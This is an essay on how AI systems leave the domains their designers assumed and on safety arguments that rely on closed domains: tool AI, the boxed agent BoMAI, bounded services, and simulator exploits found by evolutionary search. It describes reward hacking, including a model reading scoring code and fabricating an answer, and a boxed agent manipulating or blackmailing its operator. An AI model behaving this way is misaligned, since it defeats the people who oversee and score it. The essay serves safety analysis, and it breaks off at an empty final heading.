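# How AI systems leave the domains their designers assumed, and what this means for safety arguments based on those domains

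## What it means to assume a closed domain

Anyone who designs an artificial intelligence (AI) system lists, on paper or only mentally, the states the system can meet, the actions it can take, the rules that lead from one state to the next, and the channels through which it can influence anything else. Together these make up the system's *domain*. *Domain closure* is the assumption that the list is complete, so that nothing the system can do or affect lies outside it. An *exit* is an event in which the system acts, or has effects, outside its assumed domain, whether or not it sought to. Exits occur in physics simulators, hardware, software tests and commercial products. They matter for safety because some arguments that an AI system is safe depend on domain closure.

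The rules of chess, for example, define sixty-four squares, the positions the pieces can take on them, and the legal moves from each position. When a program plays chess on a computer, the computer also keeps the board in a file, runs a second program (a process) that chooses the opponent's moves, and counts down a clock. The rules include none of these, but all of them can change how a game ends. Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, described noughts and crosses to language models in a similar way, with separate files for the board, the game engine and the opponent.

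### Rich domains

Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), treats a domain as a class of problems with its own characteristic ways of acting. For example, a Go program outputs moves, and a self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes. Arbital's *Real-world domain* contrasts these with reality as a whole, which contains all other domains. There, a chess player can try to win by making funny faces to distract the opponent. A domain can be difficult even if it allows only a few kinds of action. The car has to cope with deer, burst tyres and poor sensors in real time, but it responds to all of them with the wheel and the pedals. If its software ran a hedge fund and hired a human driver with the profits, its actions would fit only within the domain of reality as a whole.

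In *Logical game*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the closed version of chess "logical chess". Its universe contains only the board and two players, and the rules of the game are the laws of physics. In real-world chess, a player can also bribe the opponent, drug him, or rearrange the pieces while he looks away. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* adds bribing the referees, sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated, and making badly designed circuits behave as a radio to reach a nearby wireless network.

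A domain is *rich*, relative to human intelligence, if its space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to find all the best ones, and if its known workings do not let people rule out with certainty that some event will occur or that some goal is attainable. Noughts and crosses, taken as pure logic, has neither property. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Logical chess is too large to search, which is why a strong program surprises the people who wrote it. But its rules still guarantee that, however good the program is, each bishop stays on squares of one colour and no sequence of moves can take money from the opponent's bank account. Yudkowsky therefore does not count it as rich. When noughts and crosses is played on a real computer, its rules alone no longer give such guarantees,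 because what can happen also depends on the wiring, the operating system and whoever is in the room.

Decision theorists had already met both difficulties. Leonard Savage, who invented Bayesian decision theory, restricted it to "small worlds", in which a person can examine every consequence before choosing. His son quotes him in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) as saying that this is impossible even in a game of chess. Yet Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, counts a game as a small world almost by definition. The two remarks are compatible if Savage meant the work of searching through the consequences and Binmore meant the completeness of the list of them. Binmore himself worries about what the list omits, writing that a format of axioms and theorems "closes the mind to factors that are not written into the formalism".

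Arbital claims that almost all real domains are rich, because most things in the world interact with many others. More precisely, it says people should assign at least a one-in-three chance that they cannot anticipate a superintelligence's strategies, unless its options are as limited as those of a machine that only determines whether statements have proofs in standard set theory. That figure is a stipulation with no measurement behind it. The argument from interaction is also weaker than it looks. A pebble thrown on Earth does pull on the Moon, but Arbital concedes that nobody could usefully steer the Moon that way. Interaction creates a worrying exit from the assumed domain only where the effect is large enough to matter or a system can control it.

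### A formal definition

Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The standard way to describe its domain is as a Markov decision process (MDP). *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a function giving the probability of each next state, and a function giving the reward. Closure can be defined without the reward function.

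Let the designer's model consist of states $S$, actions $A$ and a rule $T$, where $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. The system that somebody actually builds has its own states $S'$, actions $A'$ and rule $T'$. For the chess program, a state in $S'$ includes the contents of every file and the temperature of the processor. Two maps lead back to the model. The map $f$ takes each real state to a modelled one, so that a great many conditions of the computer all count as the same chess position. The map $g$ takes real actions to modelled ones, so that a particular burst of electrical signals counts as "knight to f3". Closure then requires, for every real state $s'$ and every action $a'$ open to the system there, that $g(a')$ exists in $A$ and that

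$$f(T'(s',a')) = T(f(s'),\,g(a')).$$

Making the real move and then reading off the position gives the same answer as reading off the position and then looking up the move in the rules. Where outcomes are random, both answers are probabilities over modelled states.

A pair of maps with this property is a homomorphism. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives the version for MDPs, which also requires the rewards to agree. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for maps that merge states and leave the actions alone, that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) has exactly the same value in the model as in the full system, and that the best attainable value is also the same. So if the model is exact, no strategy in the real system can do better on average than the best strategy in the model. Designers can use this to test a model.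 If a program keeps winning from positions that are lost against correct play, and its opponent is known to play correctly, then something outside the listed rules is determining the results.

No physical machine matches its model exactly. In *When does a control system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026) compare how a physical system evolves with how its abstract description evolves, and call the description faithful if the two end up within an error $\varepsilon$ that suits the problem. With this tolerance, the pebble and the Moon can be ignored. To find out whether the match holds, they propose testing enough starting states to be confident that it does. The claim that a domain is closed therefore rests on the states someone tested, and is extended by induction to the rest. If the match fails, a scientist corrects the description and an engineer corrects the machine. Designers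 of AI systems can do either, by lengthening the list or by closing the gap.

The phrase has an older use in database logic. *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Relational Database Theory* (Reiter, 1984) uses "domain closure assumption" for the premise that the individuals in a database are the only ones that exist. The assumption is harmless there because whoever runs the database can adopt it as a convention for answering queries, but for a machine in a room it is a factual claim that could be false.

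### Four kinds of failure

The definition can break in four places.

1. *Wrong rule*: $T$ predicts the wrong next state, and the real outcome is the same every time. The chess engine has a bug that always lets a king castle out of check.
2. *Hidden state*: real states that $f$ treats as one position lead to different outcomes. The same move wins or loses depending on the seconds left on a clock that the model omits.
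3. *Missing action*: the system can do something for which $g$ has no counterpart in $A$. The program writes a new position into the board file.
4. *Outside effect*: the action changes something that $f$ discards. The game goes on by the rules while the program's search fills a disk that other software needs.

A designer can tell a wrong rule from hidden state by repeating the move from several real states that the model represents as the same position. If the same unexpected result occurs every time, the rule is wrong, but if it occurs only sometimes, the model lacks a variable. Hidden state can go unnoticed for a long time where the designer has modelled something as random. For example, a model in which the opponent picks at random among equally good replies may be right on average, and only a player who can read the opponent's random-number generator will do better than is possible in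 the model.

The equation above still holds when a move has an outside effect, because the real move leads to exactly the position that the rules predict. Full closure therefore also requires that the system's actions leave whatever $f$ discards unchanged, within some tolerance. The theorem about values guarantees the result of the game but does not cover effects on the disk. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that does not slow down for puddles and soaks pedestrians. Driving fast through puddles is optimal for travel time, and the car's model does not represent whether pedestrians get wet.

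The other cases also fit the scheme. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner took hold of a sleeping woman's hair after mistaking it for dust. This is an example of hidden state, because the robot's map had merged two real states that needed different treatment. In Boston, seagulls that would not move stopped self-driving cars, because edging forward to startle the birds was not on the cars' list of actions. The developers later added this missing action. The case also shows that closure can fail without an exit, since edging forward was possible all along but no car did it.

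Missing actions are hard to count. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a first-time video-game player who thinks the controls are the arrow keys and has no idea that the game also responds to eye movements in front of a webcam. A player who has found five actions may not know whether a sixth exists. In their model, the player can spend a turn exploring, with some probability of discovering an action. If that probability is too low, the player can never learn to play near-optimally. If it is somewhat higher, learning may take exponential time, and if it is high enough, polynomial time is sufficient. They note that a robot's designer can also be unaware of some actions, since many humanoid robots have more than twenty degrees of freedom and nobody can write out all the useful movements. A designer who relies on a closed domain is assuming that the system's chance of discovering the unlisted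 actions is negligible, usually without estimating it.

The kinds also overlap. If the program's search fills the disk, that is an outside effect. If the full disk crashes the opponent's process ten moves later, it has also become hidden state that decides the game.

Computer security has a detailed account of what happens after a program first fails. Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, treats every program as an attempt to make a general-purpose computer imitate a simpler machine that the programmer had in mind. Some of the computer's states correspond to states of the intended machine, some occur briefly in transitions between them, and the rest are what he calls weird states. Programming mistakes, hardware faults and copying errors can all put the computer in a weird state. The program then continues to apply operations written for valid states,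 and whoever supplies the input is in effect programming an unfamiliar computer.

How much harm follows depends on details that the model leaves out. Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret. He implements the same abstract machine twice, once with a plain array and once with linked lists, and lets an attacker flip one bit of memory anywhere except in a few protected cells. In the linked-list version, the flipped bit shifts a pointer, so the server misreads one of the attacker's own stored secrets as a password. While tidying up, it then overwrites the victim's password with a number that the attacker can work out and send to receive the victim's secret. For the array version, Dullien proves that the flip brings no significant advantage, because an attacker without it could achieve as much in at most 10,000 extra steps. This proof counts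 against the most pessimistic view of rich domains because it limits what one specified failure can do, though only for a tiny program and a single flipped bit. Dullien regards non-exploitability as the exception for software that gets enough attention from attackers.

### Rewarded exits and unnoticed exits

Many of these systems are *agents*, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by choosing actions, often through software tools. In Inspect, the testing software of UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), the basic agent reasons, calls a tool, observes the result and repeats. A *scorer*, either a program or another model, then decides whether the agent completed the task. The tool calls run in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to contain their effects. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the model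 may use, whether it can reach the host computer, and whether it can reach the network. In one example task from Inspect's documentation, an agent must find a hidden string using just two tools, one that runs Python code and one that runs commands in a Unix shell. With these tools, the agent can run anything that a person could type at that machine.

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by a route that does not accomplish the intended task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as a reward hack if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it. Neither condition refers to the domain, and a reward hack need not be an exit. In one of the paper's set-ups, a model acting as a salesperson can reach its quota by logging an invalid sale through a tool the designers supplied. *AI Finds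 A Way* (2026) separates cases in which the reward is flawed from cases in which the environment has bugs or omissions that let the agent bypass the challenge. Exits are mainly of the second kind, and fixing them usually means changing the environment instead of the reward. The paper rightly calls the boundary between the two kinds fuzzy. Another set-up from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues includes a task whose description file is empty. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format, and made up an answer. Whether reading the scoring code was an exit depends on whether anyone had meant it to be part of the domain.

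Some exits happen because a search process rewarded them. Reinforcement learning keeps whatever raised the score, so if an action missing from the model helps, the system will tend to repeat it and get better at it. Other exits, like the splashed pedestrians, go unnoticed because the score doesn't depend on them. Outside effects generally start out this way, since a scorer that looks only at the modelled state cannot register them, but they can earn reward once they affect the task as hidden state, as when the full disk stops the opponent. Scores that are too good for the model may reveal rewarded exits. To find an unnoticed exit, somebody has to look at what the model left out, and the agent may be unable to help, since Saisubramanian and colleagues include side effects that the agent cannot observe. An unnoticed exit also doesn't show that the system has the wrong goals, since the cars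 stuck behind the seagulls had the sound goal of avoiding collisions.

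## Safety arguments that depend on a closed domain

A *domain-based safety argument* covers the opposite case to the cars behind the seagulls: a system has the wrong goals, but its list of actions is complete and harmless. For a system with domain $D$, the argument has three premises:

1. Serious harm requires states or actions outside $D$.
2. The system can act only in $D$.
3. The system's work inside $D$ has no serious effects outside it.

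If all three are true, flawed values can do no more harm than the worst outcome in $D$, and by premise 1 that outcome is not serious. In logical chess, for example, the worst outcome is a lost game. If a programmer gets a sign wrong and trains a program to lose, the only harm is that users have a useless chess program.

Premises 2 and 3 together mean that the domain is fully closed. Premise 2 is false if the designer left out an action, and premise 3 is false if the system affects something outside the domain. A wrong rule or a hidden state weakens the argument less directly, by making the designer's estimate of the worst outcome unreliable. Premise 1 concerns what the domain contains, so it can be false even if closure is perfect. For example, a surgical robot that never moves its scalpel beyond the listed limits can still kill the patient.

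The alternative is *worst-case value alignment*, which requires a system's values to lead to acceptable behaviour whatever options it has. Let $L(v,O)$ be the harm done by a system with values $v$ and options $O$, and let $c$ be the most harm people would accept. A domain-based argument is that $L(v,D)\le c$ for every $v$, where $D$ is a fixed set of options. Worst-case value alignment requires particular values $v^*$ such that $L(v^*,O)\le c$ for every $O$. A designer who relies on the domain therefore has to know it thoroughly but doesn't need to know the system's values. Relying on values instead means getting them right even for situations that nobody has listed.

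In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted that a formal proof would be enough to make a superhuman AI safe. He imagined that the Singularity Institute, a charity that hoped to develop AI with "Friendly" values, had written a formal proof of Friendliness and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute then switched on a vastly superhuman system. The proof might formalise the wrong values, or the system's picture of the world might contain a flaw that showed only after the system had changed its surroundings. He admitted he had no tight argument for the figure. His underlying worry was that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this plan allowed none.

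Proposals that rely on a closed domain differ in what keeps the system inside it. Some rely on a limited interface, which gives the system no channel through which to do harm. Others rely on limited competence, so that the system lacks the skill to do harm, or on a limited objective, which doing harm would not advance.

### A world in which closure holds by construction

Alex Turner describes an artificial case in *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes*. The universe has two halves. People live in the left half, and by a single magical act they place a very capable AI in the right half, after which neither half can affect or observe the other. The AI's utility (the numerical score it tries to maximise) is a sum of one part for each half. Its expected utility from an action $a$ is therefore

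$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid a] = \mathbb{E}[u_L] + \mathbb{E}[u_R\mid a].$$

The left-hand term does not depend on $a$, so no plan to kill the people there or take power over them can raise the total. Turner assumes that the AI uses something like causal decision theory, which counts only an action's effects. He mentions but sets aside the possibility that, under other theories, the AI might commit itself to harming people unless it got its way.

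None of this makes the AI's values any easier to specify. An incomplete objective still produces poor results in the right half, and training could still instil a goal that nobody intended. But failure makes only the right half worthless, and everyone in the left half survives. Turner uses the example to criticize a careless use of instrumental convergence, Nick Bostrom's thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. As a reader pointed out, the AI would still have reason to pursue those means in its own half, but the danger to people also depends on whether its actions can reach them.

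Even here premise 1 needs checking, because Turner notes that the AI could use its computing power to simulate people and torture them. Another reader objected that the isolation rules out every alignment method in which people watch the AI's behaviour and correct it, and Turner replied that he was not recommending such a world. A system this isolated also cannot answer questions or design drugs for the people in the left half. Practical proposals have to let something out, so most of their difficulty lies in premise 3.

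### Limited interfaces

Karnofsky proposed letting only information out of the system. His example was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. He called such a program a *tool* and described it as two instructions. The first calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given the data, and the second summarises the calculation for the user. In an *agent*, the second instruction executes the action instead. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can leave out the instruction to execute, which ensures that premise 2 holds. Premise 3 then depends on the user, who reads the summary and decides what to do.

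Karnofsky distinguished this from an "oracle", which others had imagined as an AI with its own goals that people hold captive, giving it a reason to manipulate them. Neither instruction in the tool is to maximise anything in the world, so he saw no reason to expect a deceptive summary. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong answer first, but he thought it was no more likely than Google Maps to trick anyone.

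He also thought tools were the natural form for advanced AI. Practically all the software he knew of could run as a tool. Watson, the IBM program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could also display its best answers with their scores. He suspected, without much confidence, that any intelligence has to list and score its options before acting on one. If so, a tool with general intelligence would be possible, and people could use it to examine its reasoning, to test goals before giving them to an agent, and perhaps to solve the problem of Friendliness.

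Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes "microscope AI", which has an even narrower interface. Developers train a model only to predict data, and use transparency tools (methods for inspecting a network's internal workings) to check that it is not searching for ways to achieve a goal. They then use the same tools to find out what it has learned about the data. The model takes no actions in the world, and people use what they learn from it to make decisions themselves. Hubinger thinks this might suffice where a small number of good decisions matter most, as in running a company, but not for work that needs fine motor control or large numbers of decisions made at low cost.

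### The boxed agent

Karnofsky's tool is safe partly because it has no goal that would lead it to act outside its interface. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that does maximise reward, in surroundings intended to ensure that power over the outside world would earn it nothing. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run, but its definition is exact enough for a proof.

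BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the agent prints a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. While the door is closed, no information can leave the room. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn zero reward.

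The informal argument is that changing the outside world cannot help the agent, which chooses its actions only to raise the reward of the current episode. The agent cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the operator has given every reward of that episode. This relies on a weaker claim than premise 3. The operator may leave with a cure for cancer or a terrible idea, and Cohen and colleagues claim only that the agent gains nothing by steering what happens next. Their proposal combines a limited interface with a limited objective.

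The informal argument has a gap because BoMAI plans with a world model, which it learns in order to predict what follows from its actions, and this model may be wrong. Suppose one model equates reward with the number the operator types, and another equates it with the number the computer's memory eventually contains. Both fit all the data as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But an agent that plans with the memory model might trick the operator so that, once outside, the operator starts a process that alters the stored number.

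Cohen and colleagues respond by making such models improbable from the start. Each of their world models is an abstract computer with $\ell$ cells of working memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Before seeing any data, BoMAI gives a model a weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, so every extra cell makes the model less probable. A model can keep the outside world fixed during the episode and compute the changes afterwards, when its memory is unlimited. The memory model cannot do this, because it must predict the episode's rewards before the episode ends, and those rewards depend on what the operator will do outside.

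A world model is *benign* if the rewards it predicts match some real quantity that does not depend on outside events caused by the same episode's actions. The proof that BoMAI ends up with a benign model uses two main assumptions:

- *Prior support*: the true environment, $\mu$, is among the models that BoMAI considers. To ensure this, the set can include every computable model, which is why the algorithm is intractable.
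- *Space requirements*: any model that is not benign, but predicts the future to within a small enough error $\varepsilon$, needs more memory cells during an episode than $\mu$ does.

The safety argument for BoMAI also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. At the start of each episode $i$, BoMAI adopts the single most probable model, $\hat\nu^{(i)}$. The proof has three steps.

1. With probability 1, there comes an episode after which the adopted model is always accurate to within $\varepsilon$. This is a known result about Bayesian prediction, and it needs prior support.
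2. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that the adopted model eventually stops using more cells than $\mu$ approaches 1. To show this, Cohen and colleagues pool all the larger models into one rival to $\mu$. The chance that the data favour this rival by a factor of $c$ or more infinitely often is at most $1/c$, and a small enough $\beta$ gives $\mu$ a head start greater than $c$.
3. Suppose that both of these hold and yet the adopted model fails to be benign infinitely often. Take one such episode that comes late enough for both results to apply. The model is accurate and not benign, so by the space assumption it uses more cells than $\mu$. By step 2 it does not, which is a contradiction.

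The theorem follows:

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0} P\big(\exists i_0\ \forall i>i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)}\text{ is benign}\big)=1.$$

With a severe enough memory penalty, BoMAI will probably, from some episode onwards, expect no benefit from influencing the outside world. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions. The probability of this rises with how much BoMAI expects to learn, and falls to zero over time. A companion theorem proves that BoMAI's reward per episode is, in the limit, at least as high as the mentor's, so the agent need not be weak.

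The proof does not cover the early episodes. For those, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. As partial evidence for the space assumption, they report that among programs scoring above the median on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. They concede that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, correct or not. They think people can survive and fix this failure, for instance by asking the agent in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal. Blackmail worries them more, but an operator could defeat a threat of outside damage by doing nothing after leaving the room.

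### Limited competence

A system with a wide interface could still be harmless if it lacked the skill to do damage. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts safety arguments for AI systems into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference, and an argument from lack of skill would fall under inability.

In practice, AI systems have uneven skills. *The bullseye framework*, an essay arguing against the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, attributes this to training, which removes flaws that hurt a system's performance in its own domain and leaves the others. Bobby Fischer's belief in conspiracy theories did not harm his chess, and a flaw that does not affect chess could likewise persist in the chess engine Stockfish. The essay therefore concludes that even a generally intelligent system is likely to be especially error-prone at tasks far from its training, such as conquering the planet. It adds that developers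 may well train such a system in some of the skills this would require, including strategic planning and getting people to serve its goals.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler proposed getting general capability from many specialised systems that each perform a bounded task, an arrangement he called comprehensive AI services. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could keep growing without any system rewriting itself. Drexler distinguishes the ability to learn from competence. However good a learning algorithm is, limits on time, information and resources stop it from acquiring every skill, and its developers can decide which skills to train.

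Drexler's main example is translation, which takes in one text and puts out another. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, so the limit restricts its tasks but not what it knows. It doesn't need the machinery for developing AI, which can stay with the developers, and because the finished product is stable, they can test it at length before release. Drexler argued that people would lose little by relying on a collection of such services, since self-transforming agents would offer no important service that the collection lacked. He did not think the services were safe in every use, since they could, for example, help malicious people or make it easier to build the dangerous agents he hoped to avoid. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, he judged that his model still fitted reality "quite well", although large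 language models had developed very differently from anything he had expected.

"STEM AI", another proposal in Hubinger's overview, restricts what a model knows. Developers train it purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to check that it is not modelling anything else, especially people. A model that has never learned how people think would be much worse at deceiving them. Hubinger suggests it would also be less likely to become an agent itself, because learning to model agents makes that more likely. He expects that the best possible STEM systems would have goals that conflict with those of humans, so the case for safety depends on stopping such goals from forming or from ever concerning people.

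Hubinger says that restricting what a model reasons about is not quite enough, because a model that reasons only about engineering could still build another model that reasons about everything. He suggests checking either that the system contains no internal search for ways to achieve goals, or that any such search looks only at the immediate step. STEM AI could still have enormous benefits, since protein folding and nanotechnology are purely technical problems. But it could not help with alignment research, which requires reasoning about people, so it might make powerful technology easier to build without making that technology safer.

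Hubinger's overview also describes a direct way to keep a narrow agent within what it has learned. Developers train the agent on one problem, using a reward model based on human feedback, and train it to halt whenever a situation is too unlike its training data. The reward model then has to be right only in situations the agent recognises as familiar.

*Bounded AI might be viable*, which Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, gives a more general version. Mateusz assumes that neither a pause in AI development nor a solution to alignment will arrive in time. If developers could show that limited systems deliver most of the benefits of superintelligence, the race to build unlimited ones might lose its appeal. Mateusz pictures a space with one dimension for each capability. Some combinations of capabilities are enough to cause a catastrophe, and some lesser combinations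 are enough to produce great benefits. Systems in the "Goldilocks Zone" between these two thresholds are strong in some capabilities and weak in others. Mateusz acknowledges that the zone's existence is a conjecture, as is the claim that it is large enough to be useful.

A system counts as bounded only if its specification states how large its effects can be inside and outside its domain, and how easily people can interrupt them in each place. The specification must be enough to infer that deployment will not cause unacceptable damage. The bounds should be tighter outside the domain, because designers usually have less control there. The less certain a bound is, the more the designers need to be able to interrupt the system. They also have to understand the domain well. Mateusz therefore excludes automating AI safety research as a whole, but not automating subtasks that people can check.

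One example is a laboratory assistant that searches for drug candidates and tests them on cells or organoids (miniature organs grown in a dish). It needs to understand the literature and design experiments, but it must not be good at persuading people or at the computer engineering that would let it copy itself elsewhere. A person or a conventional program approves each experiment before it runs. Separating the useful capabilities from the dangerous ones is harder for an AI software engineer, which has to write good software yet be unable to insert deliberate vulnerabilities. Mateusz calls a domain *high-risk* when the beneficial and dangerous capabilities are hard to separate, and considers such domains common.

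A model gains abilities when developers connect it to tools and let it act over many steps, and loses some when they monitor its reasoning and block certain behaviour. Mateusz argues that bounds on capabilities have to apply to the model together with these additions, because the combined system determines the effects. Developers can therefore still restrict a model after training, if it is too weak in the relevant skills to get around the restrictions.

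The essay cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as proof that bounded systems can be valuable. AlphaFold could remove some bottlenecks in biological research, and it will not cause an existential catastrophe on its own. The essay's evidence from language models dates from early 2025, when OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly, even after someone explained how. Mateusz thought such gaps might close and suggested creating them on purpose, for instance by training a model for drug research without material on politics or society.

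The essay presents Bounded AI partly as a fix for problems with Karnofsky's idea of tool AI. Agents are more useful than tools in many domains, which tempts people to break a tools-only rule or follow its letter but not its intent, and a capable enough system might have reason to become more like an agent. Bounded AI allows agents but limits the domains in which they can be effective. In a 2024 essay that Mateusz quotes, the physicist Max Tegmark instead called for full-speed development of tools that meet national safety standards.

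### Limited objectives

A game-playing program earns a point for winning and nothing for anything that happens beyond the board. Even if it could reach the opponent's bank account, the money there would not affect its score. This safety argument relies on the system having no reason to act outside the game, so it might hold even for a very competent system with a wide interface. A reader's comment under *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*, a discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes the goal of Google Maps, if it has one, as arranging the pixels on the user's screen to show the shortest route. According to the comment, the program is "hugely 'indifferent'" between states of the world that leave those pixels the same.

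Drexler supports this with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. People usually cite the thesis to warn that a highly intelligent system might have terrible goals, but it also implies that such a system could have a limited one, such as finishing a task before an episode ends. Drexler thinks the drive for resources and self-preservation comes mainly from goals with no limit on their scope or duration, so a system with a short, bounded task would gain little from either.

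This argument secures premise 2 only if the reward measures just the board and nothing outside the board can change that measurement. Otherwise, the program could use the outside world to win. Turner's AI meets the second condition by construction, since nothing in the left half can alter what happens in the right. For BoMAI, the closed door stops the outside world from affecting the current episode's rewards, and the memory penalty makes the agent likely to learn a model that reflects this. Drexler argues that training itself can also keep a system narrow. If developers score a translation system on efficiency as well as quality, any computation it spends on other tasks lowers its score, so stronger optimisation should make it narrower.

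## Errors in physics simulators and learned world models

Drexler's argument about efficiency assumes that leaving the task lowers a system's score. In a simulated world, leaving the task can raise the score, because the simulator contains errors and some of them give the system an advantage. Developers train many robots and game-playing agents in physics simulators, where practice is fast and crashes damage nothing. The designer assumes ordinary mechanics, but the simulator only approximates it. A movement that works in the simulator but is mechanically impossible is therefore an exit from the domain the designer assumed.

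### How a simulated spring gains energy

A simulator cannot follow motion continuously. It stores the position and velocity of every object, works out the forces, computes where everything will be a short time $h$ later, and repeats. The simplest method, Euler integration, treats velocity and force as constant during each step. For an object on a spring, with position $x$ measured from the resting point and velocity $v$, this gives

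$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\,\omega^2 x_n.$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the stiffness of the spring divided by the mass of the object, so stiff springs and light objects have a large $\omega$ and oscillate quickly. The energy per unit of mass is $E = \tfrac12(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$, and in a real spring without friction it never changes. Putting the two updates into this formula makes the terms in $xv$ cancel and leaves

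$$E_{n+1} = \big(1 + (h\omega)^2\big)\,E_n.$$

The energy grows slightly with every step. If $h\omega = 0.1$, one oscillation takes about 63 steps, and the energy grows by 1% per step, or 2.7-fold in 100 steps. A spring four times as stiff has twice the $\omega$, so its energy grows by 4% per step, or about 50-fold in 100 steps.

In the terms used earlier, this is a wrong rule, since the simulator makes the same mistake every time. A programmer who watches heavy objects moving slowly may never notice it. But a search that rewards speed tries thousands of bodies and movements and keeps the fastest. Light parts that move quickly on stiff joints gain the most energy from the error, so the search selects for the error without any information about it.

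Halving the step $h$ reduces the problem but doubles the computation, and the energy still grows 1.6-fold over the same stretch of simulated time. A better fix is to update the velocity first and then use the new velocity to move the object. The spring's energy then fluctuates around the right value without growing, as long as the steps are much shorter than the spring's oscillation period. Simulators also make other kinds of errors, especially where objects touch.

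### Evolved creatures

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which copy candidate designs with random changes and keep those that score best. Several come from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) explains that body shape and movement evolved together, so the search could adjust both the size of a limb and how fast it moved.

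Sims's simulator at first used Euler integration, which worked well for typical motion. But some of his swimming creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. When he rewarded jumping instead, the search found a bug in the collision handling that shot a creature into the air if it knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way. After Sims fixed both faults, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Taylor attributes their lifelike movement as much to the accuracy of the simulated physics as to the creatures' own controllers.

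Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells. In one long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed them back out, and robots that repeated this vibrated quickly across the floor. The accuracy of the simulated physics thus depended partly on the robot's shape, a dependence that does not exist in ordinary mechanics. The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the program chose its time step.

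Patching a simulator does not always work. William Punch searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model that physicists had vetted. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

Some surprises in the collection involve no error in the physics. Sims's first walking creatures grew tall and fell over. Falling is a legitimate way to turn height into speed, so the result shows only that he had rewarded the wrong thing. In another project, researchers disabled the gripper of a robot arm, expecting the arm could only push a small box around. The search found a way to strike the box that forced the gripper's fingers open and let them close on it, so the arm could still grip the box without being able to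 command the gripper.

Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions and call them a "greatest hits" collection, so the anecdotes don't show how often such behavior occurs. They do show that a design can violate the second premise of a domain-based safety argument without doing any harm. Sims's impossible swimmers acted outside the listed rules but affected nothing beyond their simulator. The danger comes when somebody builds a design that the simulator selected. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier, with a score that rewarded low mechanical stress. The search soon produced controllers with near-perfect scores, because they applied forces so large that the number overflowed and was recorded as zero, though the force on a real deck would have been enormous.

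### Hide-and-seek

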